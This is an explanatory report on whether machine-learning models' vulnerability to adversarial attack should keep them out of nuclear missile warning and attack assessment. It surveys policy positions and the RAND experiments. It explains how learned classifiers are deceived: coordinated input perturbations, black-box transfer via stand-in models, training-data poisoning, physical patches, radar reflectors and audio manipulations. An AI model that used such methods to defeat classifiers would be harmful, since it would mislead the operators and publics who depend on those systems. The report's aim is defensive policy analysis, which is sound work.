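# The dispute over whether adversarial vulnerability disqualifies machine learning from nuclear warning

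## Nuclear warning and the ways a learned model can be deceived

Nuclear warning means detecting a possible missile attack with satellites and radars and reporting it to the people who must decide how to respond. Attack assessment follows within minutes and judges whether the attack is real, how large it is, where it came from and what it will hit. Both are part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, links, centres and procedures through which a government receives warning and directs its nuclear forces.

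Computers have helped with nuclear warning since the 1950s, mostly by following rules that engineers wrote. Armed forces are now also interested in learned models, which are software whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data. Someone who chooses such a model's inputs, or corrupts its training data, can make it give wrong outputs, sometimes through changes too small for a person to notice. A state planning a nuclear attack would have a strong reason to try this. Analysts disagree about what this weakness means for nuclear warning, and their disagreement is hard to understand without knowing how a warning reaches a president.

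### One missile, from ignition to the president

An intercontinental attack, such as a missile launched from a silo in Russia, may leave as little as 15 to 30 minutes of warning, according to *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists. A missile from a submarine may leave only minutes, since the submarine can fire from much closer. Everything described below, including the president's decision, has to fit into that time.

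The first sign of a missile launch is the plume of hot gas from its burning motors, which infrared satellites can detect from orbit. The main American satellites for this belong to the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). The most detailed public account of what happens to their data is an instruction issued in 2011 by US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for American nuclear forces. The Nautilus Institute obtained a redacted copy under the Freedom of Information Act, and its director examined it in Hayes (2026), *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. (Hays and Hayes are different people.) STRATCOM may have replaced the instruction since, though Hayes argues that the main design still holds.

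In that design, a control station in Colorado fuses the satellite data into event reports. STRATCOM splits the job into three steps. Detection means distinguishing a launch from aurora, solar glare and interference. Discrimination means using the missile's location and direction to work out whether it threatens the United States or its allies. Notification means sending the result to the command centres. STRATCOM's planners acknowledged that the settings are adjustable but that "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated".

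They were balancing the risk of false alarms, which report an attack that is not happening, against the risk of missing a real one. Hayes explains that for short-range missiles fired at troops abroad, commanders have chosen speed and accept more false reports. For an attack on North America, STRATCOM demands warning that is both quick and unambiguous. The same satellites and Colorado station serve both purposes.

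The large early-warning radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain detect the missile next. By the time it rises above their horizon, it has burned out and is coasting through space. The radars on Cape Cod and in California matter more for submarine launches, because the United States built that type in the late 1970s and early 1980s to watch for launches from Soviet submarines off its coasts. Computers can then use the radar track to estimate where the warhead will land.

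People then interpret the reports. Staff at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, correlate them, and NORAD's commander assesses whether North America is under attack. STRATCOM makes the assessment if the responsible command cannot. The network that carries these data is called the Integrated Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment system.

Meanwhile, a series of scripted conference calls brings in more people as it proceeds. Hays describes an initial call in which officers assess the warning data, a missile attack conference if the evidence of an attack grows stronger, and a final call to oversee the sending of orders. The president joins with the defence secretary and senior commanders, chooses among prepared strike options if he decides to respond, and proves his identity with codes from a card that he carries or keeps nearby.

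A submarine-launched missile leaves less time for the same steps, and discussion between people is shortened first.

### Two kinds of sensor, and the option to fire first

After computers twice produced false warnings of a Soviet attack, in 1979 and 1980, the Pentagon issued guidance that warning should rest on two independent sources that work on different physical principles. In practice these are usually infrared satellites and radar. Specialists call this rule dual phenomenology. The reasoning is that sunlight on a cloud may look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor but will not produce a radar track, and whatever confuses a radar will seldom also give off infrared light like a rocket motor.

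Hays notes that the term "dual phenomenology" does not occur in unclassified government documents, but the instruction that Hayes published uses it and shows that the protection comes in degrees. STRATCOM grades its infrared and radar coverage separately, as green when they reach at least 75 percent of a threat area, yellow from 25 percent, and red below that. The United States closed its south-facing radars in Texas and Georgia, so satellites could detect a missile from the south with no radar to confirm it.

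Exactly what the rule forbids is less clear. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, write that the American system issues an alert only after at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Yet Hays thinks an indication from SBIRS alone might be enough to wake the president. Both can be right if the rule governs what commanders may treat as a confirmed attack but lets them make telephone calls earlier. In that case, a mistaken satellite report can pull people into a conference and use up minutes before any radar can check it.

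The minutes matter because of launch under attack, the option to fire one's own missiles after warning of an attack and before its warheads arrive. Silo missiles sit at fixed locations that an opponent knows, so a president who waits may lose them, but they cannot be recalled once fired. The National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified records, traces the option back to American war plans. Planners had marked Soviet and later Chinese command centres, missile sites and air bases as "time urgent" targets, and wanted to be able to strike them as soon as warning came in.

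Hays uses "launch under attack" for firing after the first nuclear detonations and "launch on tactical warning" for firing before them. Many other writers, and this report, use "launch under attack" for firing before them. Hays also points out that the United States deliberately leaves open whether it would fire before the first detonations, after them, or only after riding out the attack, so outsiders can't know how much weight a president would put on warning alone. But as long as firing before the first detonations remains an option, an attack assessment may have to support an irrevocable decision before anything has exploded.

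### Where a learned model could sit

By the 1970s, American warning satellites used automated recognition of infrared signatures to tell missile plumes from the background. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that missile warning systems rely on rule-based artificial intelligence to identify a launch and its trajectory, and that human operators then validate the result. To do the same job with a learned model, engineers would train it on recordings of launches and of everything that resembles one, from which it would learn to tell the two apart. Saltini and colleagues write that current systems have the potential to do this.

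A second place is tracking missiles and sorting warheads from decoys. A missile can release balloons, debris and other objects along with its warhead, and in space they all coast together. Hays reports that the US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with AI-driven algorithms to tell missile trajectories apart in cluttered surroundings. That work was experimental, and it was for missile defence, where the purpose is to aim an interceptor. The AN/TPY-2 radar, which also feeds data to the warning network, already uses algorithms to separate a warhead from other objects, but it is unclear from the manufacturer's public description whether these are hand-written rules or learned models.

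Most of the interest is in sensor fusion, which combines several sensors' reports into one judgment. The best-documented example is NORAD's Pathfinder. According to press reports from 2021, it draws on more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors to build one common picture, where operators previously looked at separate systems. Mishra and Reiner list it as a use of machine learning in NC3. However, a common picture falls short of an attack assessment, and the description does not establish that Pathfinder's output enters the system NORAD's commander relies on for the formal judgment.

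The last place a model could be used is close to the president, where it could condense reports for the people on the conference call, compare the event with earlier ones, or lay out possible responses. Saltini and colleagues write that software in command centres already presents options and their consequences, and that automated algorithms already help to characterise threats. On the public evidence, learned models that write summaries or recommend courses of action are still proposals. Adoption was presumably incomplete in March 2025, when STRATCOM's commander told Congress that opportunities exist to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML [machine learning] into the nuclear systems architecture".

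Secret work may have gone further. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that the integration of advanced AI is under way, though they acknowledge inferring parts of their account because so much is classified. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic have let American nuclear weapons laboratories, or the agency that oversees them, work with their models. This is rather thin support for a claim about warning, since those laboratories design and maintain warheads and do not run the radars. Hays, more cautiously, writes that Washington has made no explicit decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3.

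Outsiders cannot settle the matter because the rules for certifying warning systems and the data on their performance are secret. Before a system such as SBIRS may serve the nuclear mission, it must pass certification, a formal check that it will perform exactly as intended even under attack. The directives that govern certification are classified. STRATCOM also blacked out the ten measures by which it judges its theatre missile warning, which according to Hayes relate to such things as the time needed to get confirmation from a second type of sensor. An earlier paper on weapon testing, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026), adds that performance data for NC3 remain classified and that any updated methods for assessing the reliability of AI algorithms remain opaque.

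As of late 2026, public sources show that rule-based software is in service and that NORAD uses at least one fusion tool with machine learning. They also describe experiments in discrimination and many proposals. It is not publicly known whether a learned model already contributes to attack assessment. A model could also enter the warning system without an open decision to adopt it. Hays describes large new satellite constellations that may feed the system without nuclear certification. If a learned model filtered their data before it reached the certified chain, the model's mistakes could affect the rest of the chain.

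### How an opponent deceives a learned model

An adversarial attack is a deliberate manipulation of a learned model's inputs or training data that makes it give a wrong output. A model's adversarial robustness is how well it keeps giving correct outputs under such manipulation.

An invented classifier, far simpler than anything a warning centre would use, can illustrate the mechanism. It multiplies each of 100 brightness readings by a weight learned from examples, then adds up the results. It reports "launch" if the total is above zero and "no launch" if the total is below zero. In this example, every weight is either +0.5 or −0.5, and a certain real launch produces a total of +4.

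If every reading shifts by 0.1, up or down, each shift moves the total by 0.05. When the directions are random, as with ordinary sensor noise, most of the shifts cancel. The total typically moves by about 0.5 (√100 × 0.05), and the classifier still reports the launch. But if an opponent picks the direction of each shift based on the sign of its weight, every shift can lower the total. The total then falls by 100 × 0.05 = 5, from +4 to −1, and the classifier misses the launch. Reversing the shifts raises a harmless background from −4 to +1 and produces a false alarm.

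No single reading changed by more when the shifts were chosen than when they were random. With n equally weighted readings, though, chosen shifts move the weighted sum √n times as far as random ones. The advantage therefore grows with the number of inputs, and a real image has thousands or millions. As a result, a model can do very well in tests against noise and bad weather and still fail against someone trying to deceive it. Large neural networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but small coordinated changes defeat them too.

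The opponent in this example knew the model's weights. An attack made with full knowledge of the model is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the opponent has no access to the model, and in this example would have to guess more than 90 of the 100 signs correctly to hide the launch. Random guessing gets about 50 right and does no better than noise. Real attackers can improve on guessing by training a stand-in model on similar data, because inputs that fool one model often fool another. Keeping a warning model secret would therefore help its owner but would not make the model safe.

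The opponent could also alter each reading as he pleased. That assumes a digital attack, in which he changes the data after the sensor has produced them, so he needs access to the link or the computer. In a physical attack, he instead alters the scene that the sensor observes, by changing its heat, its reflections or the objects in it. This requires no network access, but it is less precise because distance, viewing angle, weather and sensor noise all distort the changes he makes. If he could influence only 60 of the 100 readings, the total would fall by 3 to +1, and the model would still detect the launch.

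In data poisoning, the opponent acts earlier, corrupting the data from which the model learns. The model's weights then come out wrong, and an undisguised launch may score below zero months or years later. Hays's first-strike scenario includes attempts to poison AI training data among the hostile acts that precede the attack. A warning model must learn to recognise foreign missiles, and foreign test launches are a natural source of examples, but the country that conducts the tests decides what they look like.

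The same 100 weights would create the same weakness if an engineer had set them by hand. But engineers who write rules usually work with a few quantities and can explain why each is there. A learned model may contain millions of weights that nobody chose, and a person who inspects them often cannot tell in advance which inputs would make it fail.

### The question in dispute

May a learned model contribute to attack assessment, given that an opponent will try to make it fail?

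This question is separate from whether a machine may order a launch, a decision that several governments have pledged to keep under human control. A president with sole authority over nuclear weapons can still base a decision on an assessment that a deceived model helped to produce. "Contribute" covers any of the stages described above, from the satellite's first filter to the summary that someone reads out on the conference call.

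Some analysts would keep machine learning out of nuclear warning because they think adversarial vulnerability will last and the consequences of a single wrong assessment are too serious. Others would allow it because they see the vulnerability as an engineering risk like jamming and decoys, which armed forces have long managed with testing, countermeasures and backup sensors. Many would allow learned models in some warning tasks but not others, under conditions that differ from author to author.

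## The case for keeping learned models out of attack assessment

In May and June 2017 the RAND Corporation, a research institute that works closely with the US armed forces, held three workshops on how artificial intelligence might change the risk of nuclear war by 2040. Geist and Lohn sorted the opinions they heard into three camps, which they named Complacents, Alarmists and Subversionists, in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018). The case against learned models in attack assessment combines the Alarmists' caution with the Subversionists' technical argument.

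### Three workshops and three camps

The first workshop brought 16 people to Santa Monica, many of them RAND researchers. They worked through invented conflicts and asked which uses of AI would tempt nuclear states. Nineteen people came to the second, in San Francisco. Seven described themselves as working in AI, five in national security, three in both and four in neither. At the third, near Washington, 15 participants, most of them from nuclear affairs or AI policy, discussed what they would do about the problems the earlier groups had raised.

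Complacents thought nuclear war was too complicated for AI to make much difference. For example, they doubted that a machine could tell real weapons from decoys even by 2040.

Alarmists feared that AI would upset the nuclear balance, and some of them would never entrust any part of nuclear decision-making to an algorithm, often for reasons that had little to do with adversarial attack. Some participants had seen earlier attempts to write such algorithms and were uneasy because the programs were inept and ignored the emotional and ethical side of a decision.

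Subversionists started with what an opponent could do to a learned model. In many demonstrations, a small effort to deceive such a model had produced a large error, and some researchers expected this to continue for years. Yet Subversionists did not all draw the same conclusion, because the weakness can help or harm depending on the model's job. If a state uses a model to hunt for an enemy's mobile missile launchers, being able to fool it can reassure the enemy. But an attacker who thinks he can fool a model meant to recognise a first strike may decide that the strike would work.

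The strongest technical claim at the workshops was that vulnerability to manipulation is "intrinsic to most of the learning techniques". It came from a group in San Francisco, including a prominent specialist in adversarial techniques, during a discussion of whether AI could track an opponent's launchers. The group presented this as good news, because it meant states could go on hiding their missiles. The policy people at the third workshop discussed the same techniques but reached no consensus, possibly, Geist and Lohn write, because most of them did not know the technical details.

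Geist and Lohn do not say how many people held each view, and they suspect that the workshops under-represented Complacents, since the engineers who came were more interested in AI safety than most of their colleagues. But the Subversionists gave a reason for distrust that even someone entirely comfortable with computers could accept.

### The argument and who holds each part of it

Several authors each supply a part of the argument for exclusion. Put together, it runs like this:

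1. Learned models are open to deception because of the way they learn, so better engineering will not remove the weakness altogether.
2. An opponent can exploit the weakness without access to the model.
3. Nobody has data from a real nuclear attack with which to train or test a model.
4. Testers cannot foresee every deception that an opponent might try.
5. A wrong assessment may lead to a nuclear launch, which nobody can undo.

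Therefore, learned models should stay out of attack assessment.

**Adversarial vulnerability comes from the way models learn.** Waltzman and Szayna (2019) make this argument most bluntly in *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning*, calling the vulnerability "impossible to address completely". They argue that operators may know what they set a system to learn but cannot be sure what it learned, and that an opponent can probe for the difference. They write about military machine learning in general. They discuss tank crews firing on their own side and planners making logistical errors, but never mention nuclear weapons.

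Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*, applies the point to nuclear warning. He writes that no patches exist against manipulated inputs or poisoned training data, because both exploit inherent weaknesses in today's prevailing deep learning methods, which train neural networks with many layers. Avin and Amadae (2019) make a weaker claim in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, a chapter in a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute volume. They write that despite several years of heavy research, "no robust solution has yet been found".

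The claim that adversarial vulnerability can never be fixed has much weaker support than the claim that researchers have not fixed it yet. Waltzman and Szayna do not prove the stronger claim, since being unsure what a model has learned does not show that every model has learned something an opponent can use. They also suggest that new kinds of formal verification, or mathematical proof that a system has some property, could help avert critical vulnerabilities. A safer premise is that nobody has a general fix or knows when one will arrive. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in June 2026, still called adversarial robustness historically very challenging, though it offered no new experiments.

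Geist and Lohn discuss two ways to attack a learned model besides hacking, which threatens any computer. An opponent could poison the training data by recruiting an insider, breaking in to switch the files, planting false samples in public data, or setting a false precedent with his own behaviour. He could also manipulate the model's inputs, which they stress requires no access to the trained system.

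Waltzman and Szayna cite an experiment in which a machine vision system mistook a revolver for a mousetrap after a simple rotation. Tamburrini describes researchers who used a cheap projector, a camera and a computer to change the light on a stop sign. People could hardly see the difference, but the AI system classified it as a 30-mph speed limit sign.

In both cases the experimenters used an everyday object that they could turn or light largely as they liked. An attacker would find it harder to control how a missile plume looks from orbit. Geist and Lohn acknowledge that deception may be more difficult in nuclear matters, where an opponent might have to move forces in a particular pattern or release statements in a particular order. They claim only that this could work in principle. The evidence that such deception can work "without access" is much stronger than the evidence that it can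 be done "easily".

**Real attack data do not exist.** Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and there has never been a nuclear exchange, so Geist and Lohn write of "a complete lack of real training data". They add that simulations, wargames and exercises might help, and that people lack this experience too.

How much the gap matters depends on what the model is used for. A model that detects rocket plumes can learn from test firings and space launches, but there are no examples from which a model, or a human officer, could learn to judge whether forty plumes are the start of a war. Tamburrini worries that even launch data may be too scarce, though he assumes for the sake of argument that engineers could collect or synthesise enough.

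The commentator in AI Frontiers also cites the absence of data and the difficulty of making models robust, but uses them to predict that governments will not let machines decide to launch. That prediction does not cover a model that filters satellite data for a human commander.

**Testers cannot foresee every attack.** Geist and Lohn want any AI system involved in escalation or launch decisions to undergo rigorous testing, including by people who play the adversary. But such testing is fully effective only if the testers can imagine everything an adversary might do, which Geist and Lohn call an "impossibly tall order".

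A model's error rate on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to how it will perform against an opponent. Suppose a model gets all of 3,000 simulated cases right. If those cases are a fair sample of what it will face, its true error rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, since a worse model would have had less than a 5 percent chance of getting them all right. But the sample is no longer fair if an opponent searches for a rare input that makes the model fail and then uses it.

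Avin and Amadae add that developers often cannot scrutinise learned behaviour as closely as written rules. Shanahan (2025), a retired American lieutenant general, extends the worry beyond the model. He writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that no current simulation can capture the whole nuclear command enterprise in a real crisis, and he considers exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient.

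**An error may be irreversible.** Tamburrini argues that any statistical classifier will sometimes be wrong, and that in nuclear warning a single mistake, however rare, may have existential consequences. Shanahan writes that the standard for accuracy and reliability in nuclear operations is "absolute".

No warning system meets that standard if it is taken literally. STRATCOM's planners accepted that they could never eliminate anomalous reports from their infrared satellites. People also have to assess a false report before anyone launches a missile. Tamburrini recalls September 1983, when the Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for missile engines. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov judged that the alarm was false, later explaining that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. Tamburrini sees this as a lesson in the value of human common sense. But the warning system failed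 dangerously decades before deep learning, which weakens the case for treating the existing technology as the safe choice.

### Exclusion, delay and closer scrutiny

Of these authors, only Avin and Amadae call for a ban on machine learning (ML). Their table of protective measures lists "No autonomy; no ML" for nuclear decision procedures, for NC3, and for the intelligence and surveillance systems that serve nuclear forces. They count crisis intelligence and assessment among the decision procedures, so the ban covers attack assessment. They propose writing it into procurement rules and having nuclear states share it as good practice.

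Avin and Amadae draw their reasoning from computer security. Engineers protect a critical system partly by shrinking its attack surface, the points at which an attacker can interact with it. They remove functions, restrict who may do what, close input channels, and sometimes disconnect the machine from every network. Avin and Amadae argue that autonomy makes this harder, because complex behaviour needs many functions and inputs. Machine learning also adds a kind of vulnerability that rule-writing and code inspection were not designed to catch.

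They do not object to machine learning in general, and would let it help monitor conventional surveillance systems, personnel, infrastructure and supply chains for signs of tampering. They also want nuclear surveillance to combine intelligence from redundant sensors of different kinds, but without using a learned model to combine it. They justify their ban by arguing that machine learning "currently" cannot enter these systems without bringing new vulnerabilities, so their stated reason would no longer hold if someone found a robust solution.

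Saltini, lead author on the Institute for Security and Technology's primer on NC3, wrote her own commentary for the European Leadership Network. In it she calls for a moratorium on neural networks in critical NC3 systems until the technology is fully explainable and researchers have solved its limitations. She imagines a deep learning system making a false detection that nobody can explain, though some blame an unusual mix of a routine submarine drill and peculiar weather. The scenario requires no deception by an opponent. Her objection is to opacity, so a model that resisted every adversarial attack could still fail her test. "Fully explainable" is also a very demanding standard, and if no system ever meets it, the moratorium will be hard to distinguish from a ban.

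Geist and Lohn ask for adversarial testing and think AI might make early warning more reliable, but one of their findings supports waiting. Workshop participants agreed that the riskiest period comes just after AI makes a new capability possible, when errors and misunderstandings are most likely, and that the risk should fall as the technology matures and people learn its limits. A government that accepted this would have reason to keep a new model out of service for a while, but not permanently.

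In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the American government, recommended that humans keep the decision to use nuclear weapons but that AI assist with early warning, launch detection and combining data from several sensors. Tamburrini argues that nobody should take the proposed uses of AI at face value and that they need "a thorough critical assessment". He concludes more broadly that the dangers of military AI add to the motives for nuclear non-proliferation and disarmament.

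Shanahan's language suggests exclusion more strongly than his proposals do. He writes that there may be no better case for the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty about a grave harm is a reason to hold back. He considers today's large language models too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions. But his stated goal "is not to halt AI adoption". He wants detailed studies, rigorous attempts to break the systems, and disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment behind nuclear options. He acknowledges that such studies might identify cases that call for outright prohibition.

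Waltzman and Szayna conclude that operators can mitigate the vulnerabilities, although their phrase about impossibility sounds the most absolute. They recommend a manual override, continuous testing of systems that keep learning, and regular human checks to guard against a false sense of security. Their work can supply a premise for excluding learned models, but they do not recommend exclusion.

### From an incurable flaw to a ban

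The fact that nobody can remove this weakness does not mean that nobody should use the model. Geist and Lohn raise this objection themselves, writing that testers face the same impossible demand with every military system in service. Avin and Amadae also accept that no computer system is perfectly secure, and they note that banks, hospitals and air traffic control operate despite the same problem. If an incurable vulnerability were enough to disqualify a component, it would also disqualify the radars, the satellites and the officers who read the screens.

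The argument therefore needs something that sets learned models apart. One candidate is whether the defender can estimate the resources an attack would require. Avin and Amadae explain that security measures work by making attacks too resource-intensive or risky to be practical. If arming a weapon takes two people, an attacker must compromise two insiders. If a system has no network connection, the attacker must reach it physically. Within narrow domains, cryptography can raise the computing power needed to astronomical levels. The defender can say roughly what an attack would require in each of these cases, but has no comparable estimate for deceiving a learned model.

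This difference is real but smaller than it looks. Avin and Amadae also write that nobody can give such guarantees for the nuclear command and surveillance system as a whole, so a learned model would join a system whose overall security is already a matter of judgment.

A better reply is that the model is an addition. Warning centres have to accept the flaws of satellites and radars, because there is no warning without them, but they already work without learned models. Someone who wants to add one ought to show that it brings more safety than danger. Let *p* be the chance, over some period, that the present warning system causes a disaster. Let *g* be the part of that chance that a learned model would remove by catching errors, and let *a* be the new chance that it would add, mainly because an opponent might deceive it. With the model, the chance of disaster becomes *p* − *g* + *a*, so leaving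 the model out is safer only if *a* is larger than *g*.

The size of the disaster does not appear in that condition because it multiplies both sides equally. This weakens the premise about irreversible error, which feels like the strongest of the five. If a learned model would prevent more catastrophic mistakes than it caused, the horror of nuclear war would be a reason to install it. (This assumes that a missed attack and a false alarm are equally bad, which they may not be.) The stakes do rule out accepting a larger *a* for a minor benefit, such as reducing night staffing.

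The case for exclusion therefore has to rest on *a* and *g*, and its proponents have arguments about both. Tamburrini's best argument concerns *g*. If a rare mistake could be catastrophic, humans must check what the model reports, and checking is slow when nobody can follow the model's reasoning. It may use up the time that people expect faster, automated data processing to free for the human decision. If officers skip the check because they have come to trust the machine, they save that time but let errors through. The argument is strong against models whose main advantage is speed. It is weaker against a model that reduces false reports, and weaker still where officers can check an alarm against another sensor without understanding the model.

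Shanahan's appeal to precaution is the most useful idea about *a*, and it becomes stronger when combined with the point about foreseeing attacks. In peacetime, officers could count the false reports that a model had filtered out, and after some years they would have a decent estimate of *g*. They would learn much less about *a*, because an opponent who had found a way to deceive the model would have good reason to save it for a real attack. A model with a spotless ten-year record might be excellent, or nobody might have seriously tried to fool it yet. On this view, the model should stay out of attack assessment until its advocates can put a convincing upper limit on *a*.

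That is a respectable argument, and probably the best one for exclusion. But an opponent may also be saving up deceptions for the existing software and sensors, so the clean record of those systems deserves some of the same suspicion. The argument also places a burden of proof on the model's advocates, who might one day meet it. It would therefore justify keeping learned models out of attack assessment for now, but it gives no ground for calling them unfit in principle.

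Supporters of the ban still have to decide which systems it covers. Avin and Amadae expect armed forces to bring machine learning into conventional intelligence and surveillance, some of which also serves nuclear missions. In their table, they treat any such shared system as nuclear, which implies a complete ban. In their text, they are less strict and ask for at least a cost–benefit analysis and a comprehensive risk assessment. NORAD's Pathfinder is the kind of tool that could be banned under the first standard but allowed under the second. Shanahan mainly fears that leaders will place false confidence in information from such systems without knowing that AI shaped it. A rule that only kept learned models off the certified warning computers would not prevent this, and a rule broad enough to prevent it would also cover much of ordinary military intelligence.

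## The case that adversarial attack is a manageable engineering risk

The case for exclusion relies partly on the claim that nobody can say what it would take to deceive a learned model. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) investigated what it takes outside the laboratory.

RAND published the study in December 2022. One of its seven authors, Andrew Lohn, had also co-written the 2018 report on RAND's nuclear workshops. The team concluded that attacks meant to hide objects from AI pose less risk to American military systems than academic research implies, because many of them are hard to carry out and older techniques often work better. They did not study nuclear warning, but they tested the engineering view in practice, and both its supporters and its critics can use their numbers.

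### Hiding a vehicle from three kinds of sensor

Zhang and colleagues imagined an American force, "Blue", searching for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. Blue's people can look at only a small share of the data, so machine learning models scan all of it, a fusion system combines their findings, and people review what the models report. The enemy, "Red", wants the models to overlook the asset.

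The team assumed that Red could not alter data inside Blue's computers, since an intruder who got that far could do worse things than fool a classifier. Red therefore had to change something physical, such as paint, a reflector or a radio signal. Some of the experiments alter data digitally, but only to see what Red could achieve with every advantage. The team also left out decoys, which make a model report things that are not there, because time and money were short and the sponsor preferred to study hiding.

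They began by measuring how much Red needs to know about Blue's model. They trained a small neural network on CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny photographs in ten equally common classes, such as cars, dogs and ships. The network classified 73 percent of the pictures correctly. They then attacked it by shifting every pixel in the direction that most increased its error. When Red lacked the model's weights, they used a stand-in model to calculate the shifts.

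| What Red had | Accuracy of Blue's model |
|---|---|
| No attack | 73% |
| An exact copy of the model (white-box attack) | 8% |
| The training data and the model's design | 10% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The model's design only | 15% |
| Neither (black-box attack) | 18% |

Random guessing among ten classes would score 10 percent. The team also repeated the black-box attack with a stand-in model trained on heavily blurred pictures, to imitate a Red whose data differed from Blue's. Under this attack, Blue's accuracy was 20 percent.

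They tried two defences. The first was to train several models and keep spares in case Red stole the one in use. Dividing the training data among three models made each one weaker, and under the black-box attack they scored only 10 to 12 percent. The second was to scramble the pixels in a way Red would find hard to copy. This made the attacks much less effective but cut the model's accuracy by 20 percent.

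For the camera test, the team drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote property with buildings, dense foliage and open desert while a photographer filmed it from a drone at up to 400 feet. They attached printed adversarial patches to the Jeep and laid others along its route. An adversarial patch is a pattern computed to disrupt detection when it appears in an image. The test again favored Red, because the team designed the patches with full knowledge of the three detectors.

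Patches pasted into pictures by computer reduced all three detection rates to nearly zero. Printed patches had much less effect. At low heights they interfered with the detectors, which might, for example, identify the Jeep as two objects. Above about 100 feet, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern and the effect stopped.

A real surveillance aircraft might watch from 250 kilometres away. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at that distance, which would make it too large for anything that moves. Red also cannot choose Blue's viewing angle. Blue can examine each picture at several magnifications, and a patch that works at one is unlikely to work at all of them.

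For the radar test, the team used simulated corner reflectors, which are cheap three-sided metal shapes that send a radar beam straight back and appear as bright spots. A reflector one foot wide can look to a radar like an object of 500 square metres. The team added the simulated echo to the middle of military vehicles in existing radar images. They scored the model by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well it finds vehicles and identifies their types.

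The score fell from 57 to 32. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. After the team retrained the model on vehicles with reflectors, the score rose to 56. They also pointed out that a bright spot attracts attention and might lead Blue to send a camera. Red could do better with a transmitter that feeds false echoes to the radar, since this may fool human analysts as well as the model.

The last experiment concerned intercepted speech. A model that identifies speakers by voice was right 82 percent of the time on clips from 100 Mandarin speakers. The team then altered the clips in four ways. The sophisticated method, the Carlini-Wagner attack, adds calculated noise too faint for people to hear, and it lowered accuracy to 70 percent. Turning down the volume lowered accuracy to 75 percent, and adding static lowered it to 56 percent. Reducing the sampling rate, the number of times per second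 that a recording measures the sound, was one of the simplest methods and did the most damage, lowering accuracy to 32 percent. A reduction of a tenth was enough to do serious harm, and a human listener would not notice it.

### Why easy deception might be reassuring

One argument for treating adversarial attack as manageable is that a sensible opponent would use simpler methods. A calculated pattern has to survive printing, distance, weather and an unknown viewing angle, while static and false radar echoes are easier to produce and often do more damage. Armed forces already have to cope with this kind of interference, whether or not they use learned models, so adopting a model adds little new danger.

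Zhang and colleagues write of learned models that "a stubborn adversary will always find a way to break the system", and that the defender's job is to make this costly and difficult. They compare this to electronic warfare in the Second World War, when armed forces fielded radars and radios they knew an enemy could defeat.

The team therefore recommended that the Department of Defense ask, for each system, whether an enemy has any reason to interfere with it, what the enemy could feasibly do, what that would cost, and what the department could do in return. The department should also keep model weights and training data secret, and reproduce published attacks to see which ones work. When the team tried this, they could not reproduce some of the attacks, and they suspected that researchers had published their most flattering examples. They also wanted designers to process each input in several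 ways and combine different sensors.

Finally, they recommended support teams that watch for odd patterns of failure and retrain a model quickly. Once Blue knows about an attack, retraining against it is usually easy, so Red can use each trick only until someone discovers it. The team estimated that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks and installing new software takes hours.

Some people who worry much more about attacks on AI agree that the attacks work better in the laboratory than in practice. Siva Kumar and Anderson write in *AI Security*, an excerpt from their 2023 book, that the protection of AI is in its Stone Age. But they also describe a sweater whose printed swirls hide its wearer from an object-recognition system, and they say it works in controlled settings but generally fails in real ones.

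### Does the conclusion follow?

Attackers' ignorance of the model did little to protect it. RAND lists "high knowledge requirements" among the reasons attacks are difficult, but in its own test, attackers with full knowledge of the model reduced accuracy by 65 points and attackers with none reduced it by 55. RAND acknowledges that black-box attacks can work remarkably well and that revealing the model's details gave attackers only a minor advantage.

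This test probably overstates the attacker's chances. The pictures in CIFAR-10 are so alike that Red could train a good stand-in model on a different sample of them, and nobody could collect foreign warning data so easily. Red could also adjust every pixel. But if secrecy is to be a main defence, someone has to show that it works on a realistic model. The team has not done so, and recommends that the Pentagon run such tests on the models it uses.

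**A crude change of sampling rate exposed a new weakness.** Zhang and colleagues define adversarial attacks as AI-based techniques, so they treat this change as an alternative to an adversarial attack. Under a broader definition that covers any deliberate manipulation, it was the most successful attack on the voice model. A 50-point loss of accuracy matters to the model's owner whatever method the opponent used.

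The risk a learned model adds depends on whether the same trick would have worked without it. A transmitter that feeds false echoes to a radar can deceive an experienced analyst too, so in that case the model adds little risk, as Zhang and colleagues argue. But a person would not notice the change of sampling rate that disrupted the voice model, so the model introduced that weakness. The team partly accepts this, writing that attacks on speech systems are maturing to the point where the use of AI "could introduce additional risks". They also suggest training the model on many sampling rates, which would probably work against this particular change if the developers anticipate it before Red uses it.

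The comparison also put the sophisticated attack at a disadvantage. Carlini and Wagner designed it to corrupt automatic transcription, but the team used it against a model that identifies speakers. Against transcription, it succeeded every time the team fed the altered audio directly into the computer. They made a model transcribe "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward", although a listener would have heard no change. The attack failed when they played the audio into a microphone and sent it by radio, but in a separate radio test, even unaltered speech arrived too noisy to transcribe. They also mention a newer attack, FAKEBOB, which works without access to the model. It succeeded 70 to 100 percent of the time when played aloud, although mostly in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker next to the microphone.

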